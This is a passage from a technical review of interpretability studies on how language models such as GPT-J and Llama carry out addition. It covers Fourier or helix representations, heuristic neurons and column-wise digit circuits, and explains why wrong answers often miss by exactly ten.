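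The same noise causes few errors if the model has the correct last digit. Under the nearest-number rule, an estimate with a standard deviation of 2.2 gives the wrong answer in about 2.5% of sums, so adding a reliable units digit raises accuracy from 18% to more than 97%. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles serve as a kind of error-correcting code. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* reports similar evidence for three-digit sums. Its linear probes recovered the model's output poorly, and the digits were arranged in a circle in the deeper layers.

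### Ten away scores almost as high as the right answer

It is easy to work out which wrong answers a set of circles would favour. The calculation here is an illustration, not a measurement from any model. Suppose that each candidate answer gets a score for how closely its position matches the sum's position on each circle. For a candidate *d* away from the right answer, the match on a circle of period *T* is cos(2π*d*/*T*), which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposite sides. With equal weights on the four periods, the score is

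*S*(*d*) = cos(2π*d*/2) + cos(2π*d*/5) + cos(2π*d*/10) + cos(2π*d*/100)

| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 |

A number ten away is by far the nearest rival. Even an answer that is off by 50 scores higher than one that is off by 1 or 2. (An answer 2 away beats one 1 away because it has the right parity.)

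The circles also differ in how much error they can tolerate. If the circle of 100 is off by more than 5 units, or 18 degrees, a number ten away becomes a better match than the right answer. The circle of 10 can be off by about 94 degrees before any wrong answer matches better, because the circles of 2 and 5 still indicate the right last digit. If every circle had the same amount of angular noise, errors of ten would therefore appear at much lower noise levels than small errors.

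### GPT-J's wrong answers

GPT-J answered with a number in more than half of the sums it got wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that 45.7% of these wrong numbers were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were exactly ten too high, for a total of 73.6%. Replacing one random digit of a two-digit answer would produce an error of exactly ten only about 10% of the time. Under the nearest-number rule, an estimate with a standard deviation of about 3 would produce errors of ten roughly as often as GPT-J makes them.

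They considered two explanations for the errors of ten. The model might fail to carry when it builds the helix for the sum, or it might build a good helix but make a mistake when converting it to logits.

#### The test for lost carries

If lost carries caused the errors of −10, these errors should occur only when the units digits add up to ten or more, because otherwise there is no carry to lose. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with a chi-squared test. They grouped the cases by whether the error was −10 and whether the units digits required a carry, then compared the number in each group with the number expected if the two were unrelated. A large enough total difference would indicate a link. They found no significant link at the usual 5% threshold and concluded that this falsified the carry explanation.

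The null result suggests that lost carries are not the main cause of GPT-J's errors of −10, but they could still account for a minority. At least half of the model's 1,950 wrong answers were numbers, so there were at least about 445 errors of −10 and 530 other numeric errors. Units digits add up to ten or more in 45% of random pairs. If every error of −10 were a lost carry, that share would be 100% among them, and a test of this size would certainly detect the difference. If only some were lost carries, the share would rise less and be harder to detect. With these counts, and 45% as the share among the other errors, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if about one error of −10 in six were a lost carry. If it were one in ten, the chance would be below 50%.

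The comparison group appears to be GPT-J's other errors, not the sums it got right. If carrying made all kinds of error more likely, sums with a carry would be common in both groups, and the test would show no link even though carrying mattered. Comparing error rates between sums with and without a carry would show whether carrying matters.

The null result is also evidence against the crude estimate that uses only the tens digits. That method gives answers ten too low only when the units digits add up to 14 or more, so all its errors of −10 would fall on sums with a carry. The null result is much weaker evidence against column-by-column addition in general. A model that carried correctly but then made a mistake adding the tens digits could answer 85 for 36 + 59, and could also answer 72 for 41 + 41, which has no carry.

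#### Periodic logits and a downward slope

Kantamneni and Tegmark set carrying aside and looked at the logits for all possible answers from 0 to 198. They first examined the 693 neurons with the largest direct effect on the output and found that each typically raises and lowers the logits of numbers at regular intervals. In the final logits, the most common period was 10, so when the model strongly promotes 95, it also promotes 85 and 105, much as in the illustration.

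That would make errors in both directions equally common, but GPT-J's answers were ten too low 1.6 times as often as ten too high. The logits also had a general downward slope, which favored smaller numbers. Adding a slope of −0.01 per unit to the illustration raises the score of 85 from 3.81 to 3.91 and lowers that of 105 to 3.71, relative to a right answer at 4.00. The right answer then scores 0.09 above 85 and 0.29 above 105, so the same random noise will produce more errors of −10 than of +10.

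The slope explains this imbalance well. Kantamneni and Tegmark also use it to explain why GPT-J fails more often when the numbers are large, but this is less convincing because a straight slope gives 85 the same advantage over 95 as it gives 175 over 185. For large sums to be harder, the slope would have to steepen or the helix would have to be less accurate for them. The second seems plausible, given the jump at 100.

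The periodic logits also don't show that the fault lies in the final step. They appear for sums in general, so they explain why 85 ranks second but not why the model sometimes outputs it. A helix whose circle of 100 was off by 20 degrees would cause the same error even if later layers used it correctly, and the error would not depend on the units digits. Replacing the model's own state with an ideal helix on the sums it gets wrong would distinguish these possibilities. If that corrected the answers, the fault would be in how the model builds the helix.

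### Removing long or short waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had earlier produced errors of both kinds on purpose, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model, on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of a test set right. They treated the logits that each attention step and each MLP contributes as a mixture of waves over the numbers from 0 to 520. Then they removed all the waves in a chosen range of periods, changing the outputs as little as possible otherwise. The boundary between long and short waves was a period of 10.4, so a wave of period 10 counts as short.

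| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (low frequency) | 99.1% right | 35.9% right | 5.9% right |
| Short (high frequency) | 78.4% right | 98.1% right | 27.1% right |

Removing the long waves from the MLPs badly damaged performance, and every error was a multiple of ten, such as 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from attention did less damage, and every error was smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines its remainder after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. The illustration would produce both kinds of error. Without the circle of 100, the numbers 85, 95 and 105 all score 3.00. With only that circle, 95 scores 1.000 and 94 scores 0.998, so a tiny amount of noise could put 94 ahead.

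This evidence covers a whole test set, so it is much broader than the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which changed the answer to a single sum. Both have the weakness that the researchers caused the errors. The intact model got only about nine of the 3,420 test sums wrong, too few to show whether its own errors look the same.

The paper's best comparison for natural errors is a copy of GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained on addition alone, from random starting weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy and showed no sign of the short waves. Its errors were frequently off by one and never by more than 2. So a model that estimates the sum but has no last-digit path does make small misses, as most people would expect of an approximate calculation. The short waves seem to come from ordinary language training. When the researchers gave a smaller GPT-2 the number embeddings of a pre-trained model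 (the lists of numbers that a model first turns tokens into) and trained the rest from scratch, its accuracy rose from 53.95% to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at errors in models that they had not trained on addition. The share of errors that were multiples of ten was 93% for GPT-J, 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM-2 and 100% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the answers have three digits, and changing one random digit of a three-digit number produces an error that is a multiple of ten two times in three. Phi-2's share is only slightly above that baseline, while GPT-J's is well above it. The 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is impressive only if they made a fair number of errors. An exact method that drops carries would also produce errors that are multiples of ten, so the shares for the closed models, whose internal states outsiders could not inspect, are consistent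 with periodic components but don't favour them over such a method.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

The fit for Llama was weak, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a more accurate model works in a largely similar way. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the paper's results for a wider audience. The researchers located the part of the model's internal state that holds the sum, then found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to it, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching these off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

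The 28 neurons form separate groups for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the state along a direction on its group's circle, by an amount that depends on the two inputs, and the combined pushes point to the sum's position on that circle. This shows which neurons produce each circle, which is part of what was missing for GPT-J, although the finding comes from a different model.

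Two of the neurons handle parity. Switching off just these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours with the wrong parity. The illustration shows the same effect. Without the circle of 2, the right answer's lead over a number 1 away shrinks from 2.88 to 0.88, while its lead over a number 2 away stays at 2.51. Goodfire suggests that small circles likely exist because they help to distinguish nearby numbers. For example, 16, 17 and 18 are very close together on the circle of 100, and parity helps to tell 17 from the other two.

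The additional periods of 20 and 50 lower the score of numbers ten away from the right answer, because numbers ten apart are on opposite sides of the circle of 20. With equal weights on all six periods, the right answer scores 6.00, a number 20 away 3.50, a number 2 away 3.27 and a number 10 away 3.12. The right answer's smallest lead over any number within 50 on either side grows from 0.19 to 2.50, and numbers ten away no longer have the second-highest score. This might partly explain why Llama is so much more accurate than GPT-J. It also shows how much the prediction of errors of ten depends on the periods and their weights. GPT-J may have longer periods that the four-circle helix leaves out, and the real weights are unlikely to be equal.

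All six periods divide 100, so none of these circles can distinguish 14 from 114. When Feucht and colleagues copied the state for "six months after August", which Llama treats as 6 + 8, into an ordinary addition prompt, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14. They suggest that the model never needs a hundreds digit for questions about months. In ordinary addition, something other than these circles has to supply that digit.

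The month questions also show where some wrong answers originate. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying the state from them into an addition prompt produced the right sum, 30, in 63% of the interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month. The split may be different for GPT-J's errors of ten, but researchers could use the same method to study them.

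Goodfire describes this story as compelling but incomplete. To change the answer by moving the state along the circles, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues have probably missed some neurons with long periods, which matter most for the rough size of an answer.

### Do cleaner waves mean fewer errors?

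If errors come from imprecise circles, a model should be more accurate when its states follow the wave pattern more closely. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), using a probe that reads a number by fitting sine waves to the internal state. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe recovered the correct result much more often when the model went on to answer correctly. For addition, it could also read the result earlier in the network than previous methods had. Štefánik and colleagues take this as evidence against Zhou and colleagues' view that the model refines its answer gradually.

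They then tried to repair wrong answers. For each number, they constructed an artificial state that the probe would read as that number, and when the model was wrong, they mixed in the state for the correct answer. This fixed up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. This is limited evidence because the researchers supplied the right answer. It shows that later layers can use a clean wave pattern, but not that a blurred one caused the error. It also reveals little about near misses in addition, since the tests were on other operations and counted only whether an answer was exactly right.

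Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used a similar probe on the input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. In the 1B version of Llama 3, the probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only 4 could occur in their addition test, which used numbers from 1 to 499. About 0.4% of all pairs in that range contain a 4, but 4.61% of the model's errors involved a misread number, more than ten times the expected share. Adjusting the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern cut the error rate on sums involving these numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. The researchers did not supply the answer here, so this is better evidence that a poor wave pattern causes errors, though on a very small scale.

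For other models, the share of addition errors that involved a number the probe misread ranged from 1.24% to 41.22%. The high figures are hard to interpret, because when the probe misreads many numbers, many correctly answered sums will also contain a misread number. The embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, show little of the wave pattern, yet Kadlčík and colleagues measured an error rate of only 0.05% on addition.

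## Many partial rules that add up to an answer

The accuracy of OLMo 2 32B suggests that a model may not need an orderly set of circles to get sums right. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) go further in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. They argue that language models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm for arithmetic. In their account, many individual neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180 or an even first number. Many of these neurons slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit their pattern, and these small contributions add up to favor the right answer.

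### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems such as "226-68=", with numbers from 0 to 300 and one-token answers. To find the parts of the model that matter, they used only problems it got right.

The researchers used activation patching, replacing one component's activity at a time with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards that problem's answer. Six attention heads and the MLPs accounted for 97% of Llama's performance on addition. Three of those heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the equals sign. A linear probe could read the answer reliably only at that position and from about the middle of the network onwards, so the MLPs in the second half probably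 produce it.

The researchers then patched the neurons in those MLPs one at a time. Only a few had a large effect. They kept the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, and held the others at their average activity. The model still produced the right answers, which left 3,200 neurons to explain for each operation.

### Sorting the neurons into rules

Each neuron has an activation pattern, which shows the problems it responds to, and a fixed set of tokens whose logits it raises. One neuron in Llama's last layer mainly raises the numbers from 250 to 259. Another raises 63, 163, 164, 363 and 464, among others. After looking through many such neurons, Nikankin and colleagues defined these types of rule:

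- A range rule covers numbers in an interval, such as 240 to 270.
- A modulo rule covers numbers with a given remainder, such as even numbers or multiples of 8.
- A pattern rule covers numbers with given digits in given places. "Ends in 5" belongs here, although it is also a remainder after division by 10.
- An identical-operands rule covers problems such as 36 + 36.
- A multi-result rule, which they used only for division, covers a few unrelated answers.

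Range, modulo and pattern rules can apply to either input or to the result. Neurons that respond to only one input often don't directly make plausible answers more likely, and seem to pass information to later layers instead.

A program then matched neurons to rules. For a rule covering *k* problems, it found the *k* problems on which a neuron was most active. If the rule was about the result, the program first multiplied the activity by how much the neuron raised the right answer. It matched the neuron to the rule if the rule covered at least 60% of those *k* problems. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

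The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to last digits would have an overlap of about 10% with "the result ends in 5", which covers a tenth of all sums, but about 50% with "the result is even", which covers half. The program also tests many rules on each neuron, including 83 different remainders. Running the same program on scrambled activation patterns would show how much of the 91% is due to chance.

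Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same classification to neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for equations, Python code and word problems alike. For addition written as an equation, they counted 808 neurons with a pattern rule for the result, 596 with a modulo rule for it and 387 with a range rule for it. Only 22 neurons responded to one specific result, so the model isn't simply looking up each answer. (A neuron can appear in several of these counts.)

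### Switching off the rules

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons with a given rule and tried 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy usually fell more on the covered problems. The average drop was 29 points, from 95% to 66%. They say it wasn't larger because some neurons fail to respond to problems that their rule covers, and because several other rules also contribute to each answer.

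In the second experiment, the researchers started from a problem instead of a rule. They worked out which rules apply to the problem and switched off the neurons that best match those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons that match unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in the finished model and at every earlier stage of training they tested.

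These experiments are good evidence that the labels describe something real about the neurons, because the researchers could choose which neurons to remove by looking only at the problem. They are weaker evidence that there is no algorithm. If a model added by rotating circles, the neurons that performed the rotation would also respond to patterns in the numbers, and removing them would also make the answer wrong.

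### Three rules for 36 + 59

An invented example shows how such rules could produce near misses. Suppose broader rules have already narrowed the answer to the numbers from 80 to 109, and three rules remain. A range rule adds 2 points to every number from 90 to 99. A last-digit rule adds 3 points to numbers ending in 4 or 5. This rule is deliberately imprecise, like the real neuron that raises both 163 and 164. A parity rule adds 1 point to odd numbers.

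| Candidate | Range | Last digit | Parity | Total | Without range | Without last digit | Without parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 94 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 91 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 85 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 105 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With all three rules, 95 scores highest. Without the range rule, it ties with 85 and 105. Without the last-digit rule, it ties with the other odd numbers in the nineties, and without the parity rule, it ties with 94. If the model is slightly biased towards smaller numbers, as GPT-J is, the answers are 85, 91 and 94 respectively, which are off by 10, 4 and 1. If the last-digit rule covered only numbers ending in 5, losing the parity rule would not change the answer. Such redundancy would explain why the model so often still answers correctly after losing a whole rule.

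In every case, 95 still has the highest score or ties for it. In general, no number can outscore the right answer, however many rules are missing, as long as each active rule covers the right answer and gives the same number of points to every number it covers. A missing rule therefore causes an error only in combination with something else, such as a general preference for small numbers, a rule that gives some of its numbers more points than others, or a neuron that responds to a problem it shouldn't.

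### Why the model gets some problems wrong

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that Llama gives wrong answers mainly because the rules that apply to a problem raise the right answer too weakly, not because too few rules apply. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had an applicable rule for the problems it got wrong, but their total contribution to the logit of the right answer was slightly lower.

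The difference is small, and it concerns only contributions to the correct answer. A model answers 85 instead of 95 because 85 has a higher logit, so the contributions to 85 matter as much as the contributions to 95. A problem with many applicable neurons could also have many that raise a wrong answer. Researchers could run a much better test with the same measurements by adding up the contributions to every candidate and checking whether the model gave the one with the highest total.

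*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* offers some support for the idea that the right answer is present but too weak. It reports that probes could read both the model's own answer and the true one from its internal state, and that comparing the two helped to predict errors. But the digits of the two inputs were also readable, with accuracies between 88% and 100%, so a flexible probe might work out part of the true answer itself.

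Naganna and colleagues tried to repair errors on problems that a model got wrong as an equation but right as code or as a word problem. They copied neuron activity from the successful run into the failed one, using only the neurons that ranked in the top 50 of their layer in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, copying the activity of these neurons, at most 800 in total, corrected more than 97% of the failed sums. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

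The failed runs already had the neurons they needed, but with the wrong levels of activity. This agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that a lack of rules is not the problem. But an account based on circles would predict the same repair, because the successful run contained the right answer and the copied neurons are among those that produce the answer. Copying one family of neurons at a time would be more informative. If the range neurons alone corrected answers that were off by ten, and the last-digit neurons alone corrected the small misses, the rules would in effect form two paths.

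### Errors that belong to particular pairs

Many of the rules resemble features from the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "near 92" is a range rule and "ends in 5" is a pattern rule, but the rules combine differently. If a model uses two separate paths that each produce one result, an error of ten means that the estimate was off by more than 5. When many partial rules contribute to the answer, there may be no single estimate that went wrong.

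This leads to a different prediction about which sums fail. If the estimate has random noise, 36 + 59 is no more likely to fail than 37 + 58, which has the same answer. Suppose instead that an important range neuron responds to most pairs with a sum in the nineties, but not to 36 and 59. The model would then answer 85 for 36 + 59 and 95 for 37 + 58. Researchers could see the missing response in the neuron's activation pattern and predict the error before they saw the answer. If the neuron failed to respond across a region of the grid, nearby pairs would fail too.

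Order could also matter, since the model can have different rules for the first and second number. It might fail on 36 + 59 but succeed on 59 + 36. Rules for identical operands would make doubles such as 36 + 36 unusually reliable, but this probably doesn't apply to Llama 3 8B, because Naganna and colleagues found no neurons with such rules among the shared neurons for addition written as an equation.

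A model whose errors depend on the pair of numbers could still be using two paths. An estimate based only on the tens digits also fails on certain pairs, but a simple rule about the units digits is enough to predict which ones. Many partial rules would produce errors in a pattern too irregular to summarise in a sentence.

### An explanation for any error?

An account with thousands of neurons and many kinds of rule can explain almost any mistake afterwards. Suppose the correct answer is 95. If the model answers 94, the parity rule was too weak. If it answers 85 or 105, the range rule was too weak. If it answers 59, a neuron that responds to the second number raised the wrong token. GPT-J's many errors of exactly ten also fit if its range rules are less reliable than its last-digit rules, but the account gives no reason to expect this. The periods of GPT-J's circles make the numbers ten away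 score closest to the correct answer without this extra assumption.

The objection applies more to using the account to explain errors than to the account as a whole. The knock-out experiments tested a falsifiable prediction, that removing a rule would hurt performance on the problems it covers more than on others. There is no comparable prediction yet for how far off a wrong answer will be. Comparing 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong doesn't supply one, because weak support for 95 can't be used to predict whether the model will answer 94 or 85.

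Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They defined the rules by eye, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise, and they suggest looking for a method that avoids this bias. They also note that models with a token for each digit might work differently. They conclude from the training history of Pythia-6.9B that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely. At every checkpoint they examined, the neurons that also belonged to the final set of rules supplied an average of 79% of the rules' contribution to performance. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly say that models learn multiplication as layers of shortcuts.

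### Are the circles and the rules the same neurons?

The two accounts probably describe the same neurons, to some extent, in different words. A neuron whose activity has a period of 2 follows a parity rule, and one with a period of 5 follows a modulo rule. A period of 10 corresponds to a last-digit pattern, and a period of 100 can look like "the tens digit is 5". The neuron that raises 63, 163 and 363 would also fit easily into a wave-based description.

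How researchers sort the literature also shows how close the accounts are. Yan divides earlier work into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics. Yan puts Kantamneni and Tegmark's paper in the first group and Zhou and colleagues' in the second, although both papers describe numbers as mixtures of long and short waves.

The match is not complete. Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron that promotes multiples of 8, a period that GPT-J's helix doesn't have. In GPT-J itself, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons with fitted combinations of waves and straight lines. This kept about 75% of the performance the real inputs gave, so the helix describes most, but not all, of what these neurons respond to. Kantamneni and Tegmark also thought that Nikankin and colleagues' Llama neurons looked unlike those in GPT-J.

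Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that each write to the circle matching their own activation pattern. A loose collection of unrelated rules would not need to be organized this way. But these neurons come from one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues list 200 important neurons in each of 16 layers of the closely related Llama 3 8B. The circles could be an orderly core within a larger, less orderly set.

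*Modular Arithmetic* divides the neurons of Llama 3 8B in a third way, by which digit of the answer they affect. A parity rule depends only on the units digits, so it could be part of a units circuit, and a range rule for 900 to 999 could be part of a hundreds circuit. In one experiment, the researchers replaced one circuit's activity with its activity from another sum. This changed the intended digit and left the other two unchanged in 51% of trials for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. These circuits are much larger than the sets in the other studies, and about 60% of the neurons in an average layer belong to one of them.

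## Column-by-column addition with random slips

The digit circuits in *Modular Arithmetic* fit a simpler account than two paths, circles or thousands of partial rules. Perhaps the model uses the correct method, adding column by column and tracking the carries, but occasionally gets a step wrong. This method involves no estimate of the answer's size, but a slip can still produce a result close to the right answer.

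### Small models trained only to add

The clearest examples of column-by-column addition come from tiny networks. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a network with one layer and three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers, with a token for each digit. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so the network could not memorise all the answers.

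Because the network writes its answer from left to right, it has to work out the carries in advance. For each digit of the answer, it combines three pieces of information:

1. One head adds the two input digits in that column and drops any ten, so 7 + 8 gives 5.
2. Another head looks at the next column to the right. It registers whether the raw column sum (the two input digits without any carry) is 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9.
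3. The remaining head looks one column further right and registers only whether the raw column sum there is 10 or more.

There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each. They didn't test this directly, but they switched off the attention heads at one step at a time. At each step, most of the resulting wrong answers had the same single digit wrong. At the step that produces the ten-thousands digit, for instance, 97 answers had only that digit wrong, while the next most common pattern of wrong digits occurred 7 times. So in this network, a failure in one step usually doesn't affect the other columns.

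The network also makes a mistake without any random slip. In 445 + 555, the units carry, and the carry passes through two columns that each add up to 9. The thousands digit therefore depends on all three columns to its right, but the network uses only two. If it follows Quirke and Barez's pseudocode, it answers 0 instead of 1,000, a relative difference of 100% from a single wrong digit.

In 1.35% of random five-digit sums, a carry passes through two or more columns whose digits add up to 9. (Such a carry can start in three places, each with a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1.) *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports a similar failure rate, about 1%, for a one-layer network. Most of the network's errors could therefore come from a missing step for handling these carries, which would make it fail on the same sums every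 time.

In the same paper, they trained two-layer networks that don't have this gap. These networks classify each column as one that definitely carries, one that adds up to 9 and so carries only if it receives a carry, or one that cannot carry. They then combine these classifications from right to left before writing the first digit. In 144 + 56, the tens add up to 9 and carry only because the units do, so a network that ignored the second kind of column would answer 100 instead of 200. (The paper prints these answers as 110 and 210, apparently by mistake.) Quirke and colleagues found this algorithm in seven networks for five-, six- and ten-digit sums, all at least 99.9999% accurate.

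These networks show that a transformer can learn exact column addition, with carries. But they learned only from sums, including extra examples of the hardest carries, so they are weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

### Separate columns in general language models

Llama 3 8B reads 347 as a single token, so there is no obvious reason for it to add column by column. *Modular Arithmetic* looked for neurons that handle particular columns by scoring how well each MLP neuron distinguishes one pair of digits from another in a given column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 probably works on the units, because all three sums have 7 + 1 there. The neurons with the highest scores for a column form its circuit.

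In one swap, the researchers took 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the units circuit's activity with its activity on 261 + 512 = 773. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should change to 573.

In Llama 3 8B, swapping the hundreds circuit raised the probability of the intended answer by 46 percentage points on average, and no other mixture of the two answers gained more than 5. Swapping the units circuit was less precise. The intended answer gained 31 points, but the answer that took both its tens and its units from the other sum also gained 11. The swap also did some damage, since 30 of the 79 points lost by the original answer went to numbers that were not a mixture of the two answers.

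The swap changed the model's answer to the intended one in 44 to 54% of trials in OLMo 2 7B, depending on the column, but in only 15 to 34% in Llama 3 70B. The researchers tried seven thresholds for including a neuron and reported the best one for each circuit, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

The main experiments used only sums without carries. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers copied the units activity from 347 + 415, where the units carry, into 347 + 231. The answer that gained most was 572, which has the new units digit and the old tens digit, rather than 582, which includes the carry. They found similar results for carries from the tens to the hundreds, and suggest that a separate mechanism handles carries.

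In school addition, the digit to write and the carry both come from the column total (the column's digits plus any incoming carry), so a mistake in the total can make both wrong. If Llama computes the digit and the carry separately, it can get one wrong and the other right.

The swaps of the tens circuit are also evidence against the idea that a single rough estimate supplies all the leading digits. Changing that estimate should usually change the tens and hundreds together, but the swaps that produced the intended answer changed only the tens. This evidence is modest because most of the tens swaps did not produce the intended answer.

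Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that while the model prepares the hundreds digit, it has a large circuit for the hundreds and a smaller one for the tens that mostly disappears after a few layers, but none for the units. A model that looks only one column ahead would miss some carries that pass through a column whose digits add up to 9, much as the one-layer network does.

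### Wrong digits and wrong carries

A noisy exact algorithm can slip in several ways, and each has its own pattern of errors.

| Slip in 36 + 59 = 95 | Possible answers | Absolute difference | Wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong units digit in the answer | 90 to 99, except 95 | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| Wrong tens digit in the answer | 5, 15, and so on up to 85 | 10 to 90 | 1 |
| Misreading the 6 in 36 | 89 to 98, except 95 | 1 to 6 | 1, or 2 for 89 |
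| Dropping the carry from the units | 85 | 10 | 1 |
| Inventing a carry from the tens | 195 | 100 | 1 |

Suppose first that the slip replaces one digit of the answer with a random different digit. This produces some near misses but also many large errors. The size of the error is the difference between the two digits multiplied by the column's place value. If all digits are equally likely, they differ by *j* with probability (10 − *j*) / 45, which is 20% for a difference of 1 and 2% for a difference of 9. In a two-digit answer where the slip is equally likely in either column, about 10% of errors are off by exactly 1, another 10% by exactly 10, and 40% by 20 or more.

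Misreading an input digit has a slightly different effect, because the model adds the wrong numbers correctly. If it reads 36 + 59 as 30 + 59, it gets 89 instead of 95, with two wrong digits. If a misread digit is equally likely to become any other digit, the error also changes the carry in 37% of cases, which makes at least one more digit of the answer wrong. If the model only confuses neighbouring digits, such as 6 and 7, this happens in 10% of cases.

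A dropped or invented carry changes the next column's total by 1. In a two-digit sum, a wrong carry from the units therefore makes the answer off by ten, and one from the tens makes it off by a hundred, but neither can make it off by 1. A model can drop a carry only where there is one, which makes the answer too low, and invent one only where there isn't, which makes it too high. Since 45% of random digit pairs add up to ten or more, if both slips were equally likely whenever they were possible, 45% of the wrong carries from the units would make the answer ten too low and 55% would make it ten too high.

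A dropped carry also gives different answers depending on whether the model adds the columns in sequence or computes them separately. In 46 + 54 = 100, the tens add up to 9 and receive a carry from the units. If the model adds in sequence, as a schoolchild does, and drops this carry, it writes 9 in the tens column, carries nothing to the hundreds, and answers 90. If separate circuits determine each digit and each carry, the tens digit can be wrong while the carry to the hundreds is still correct, which gives 190. The first answer is off by 10 and has two wrong digits, while the second is off by 90 and has one. Sums like this would help to show which kind of column addition a model uses.

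GPT-J's errors don't fit the pattern expected from either random digit slips or wrong carries. Nearly three quarters of its numeric errors were off by exactly ten, far more than random digit slips would produce, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no link between its errors of −10 and carries. More answers were also ten too low than ten too high, which wrong carries would explain only if dropping a carry were about twice as likely as adding an unneeded one.

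Mistakes in adding the tens digits would fit better, but only if they usually put that column's total off by one and mistakes in the units column were rare. GPT-J's circles would produce both patterns without these extra assumptions.

### Errors that are close in digits but not in value

Levy and Geva provide the main direct evidence that the typical error is not a numerical near miss. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers and got the sum wrong, it was usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. They describe these errors as if the model had misread one digit of the input.

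About 80% of the model's wrong answers have only one wrong digit. If the model misread input digits at random and added everything else correctly, this share would be about 63%, or somewhat more if it often misread the leading digit. If it confused only digits that differ by one, such as 4 and 5, the share would be about 90%. The measured share lies between these values, so misreadings could explain it, especially if digits close in value are easier to confuse. Slips in the answer's digits could also explain it.

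Levy and Geva also tested GPT-4o to see whether the pattern holds in a stronger model. It rarely failed on easier sums, so they had to give it 15 or 20 numbers at a time (the paper mentions both). Most of its errors were again multiples of 10, and with longer numbers, errors in multiples of 100 and 1,000 also appeared.

However, sums of seven numbers may exaggerate the role of slips. The carry from a column of seven digits can be anything from 0 to 6, so a model has more ways to get it wrong than in 36 + 59. An answer with a wrong digit can also be fairly close to the correct value. For example, 823 is only 1.2% below 833, so the errors of 100 are better evidence for Levy and Geva's argument than the errors of 10.

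#### Comparing two numbers

Levy and Geva's second experiment involves no carries. They took all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 that differ in exactly one digit and asked Llama 3 8B which was larger.

| Digit that differs | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 259 | 6% |
| Tens | 140 | 3% |
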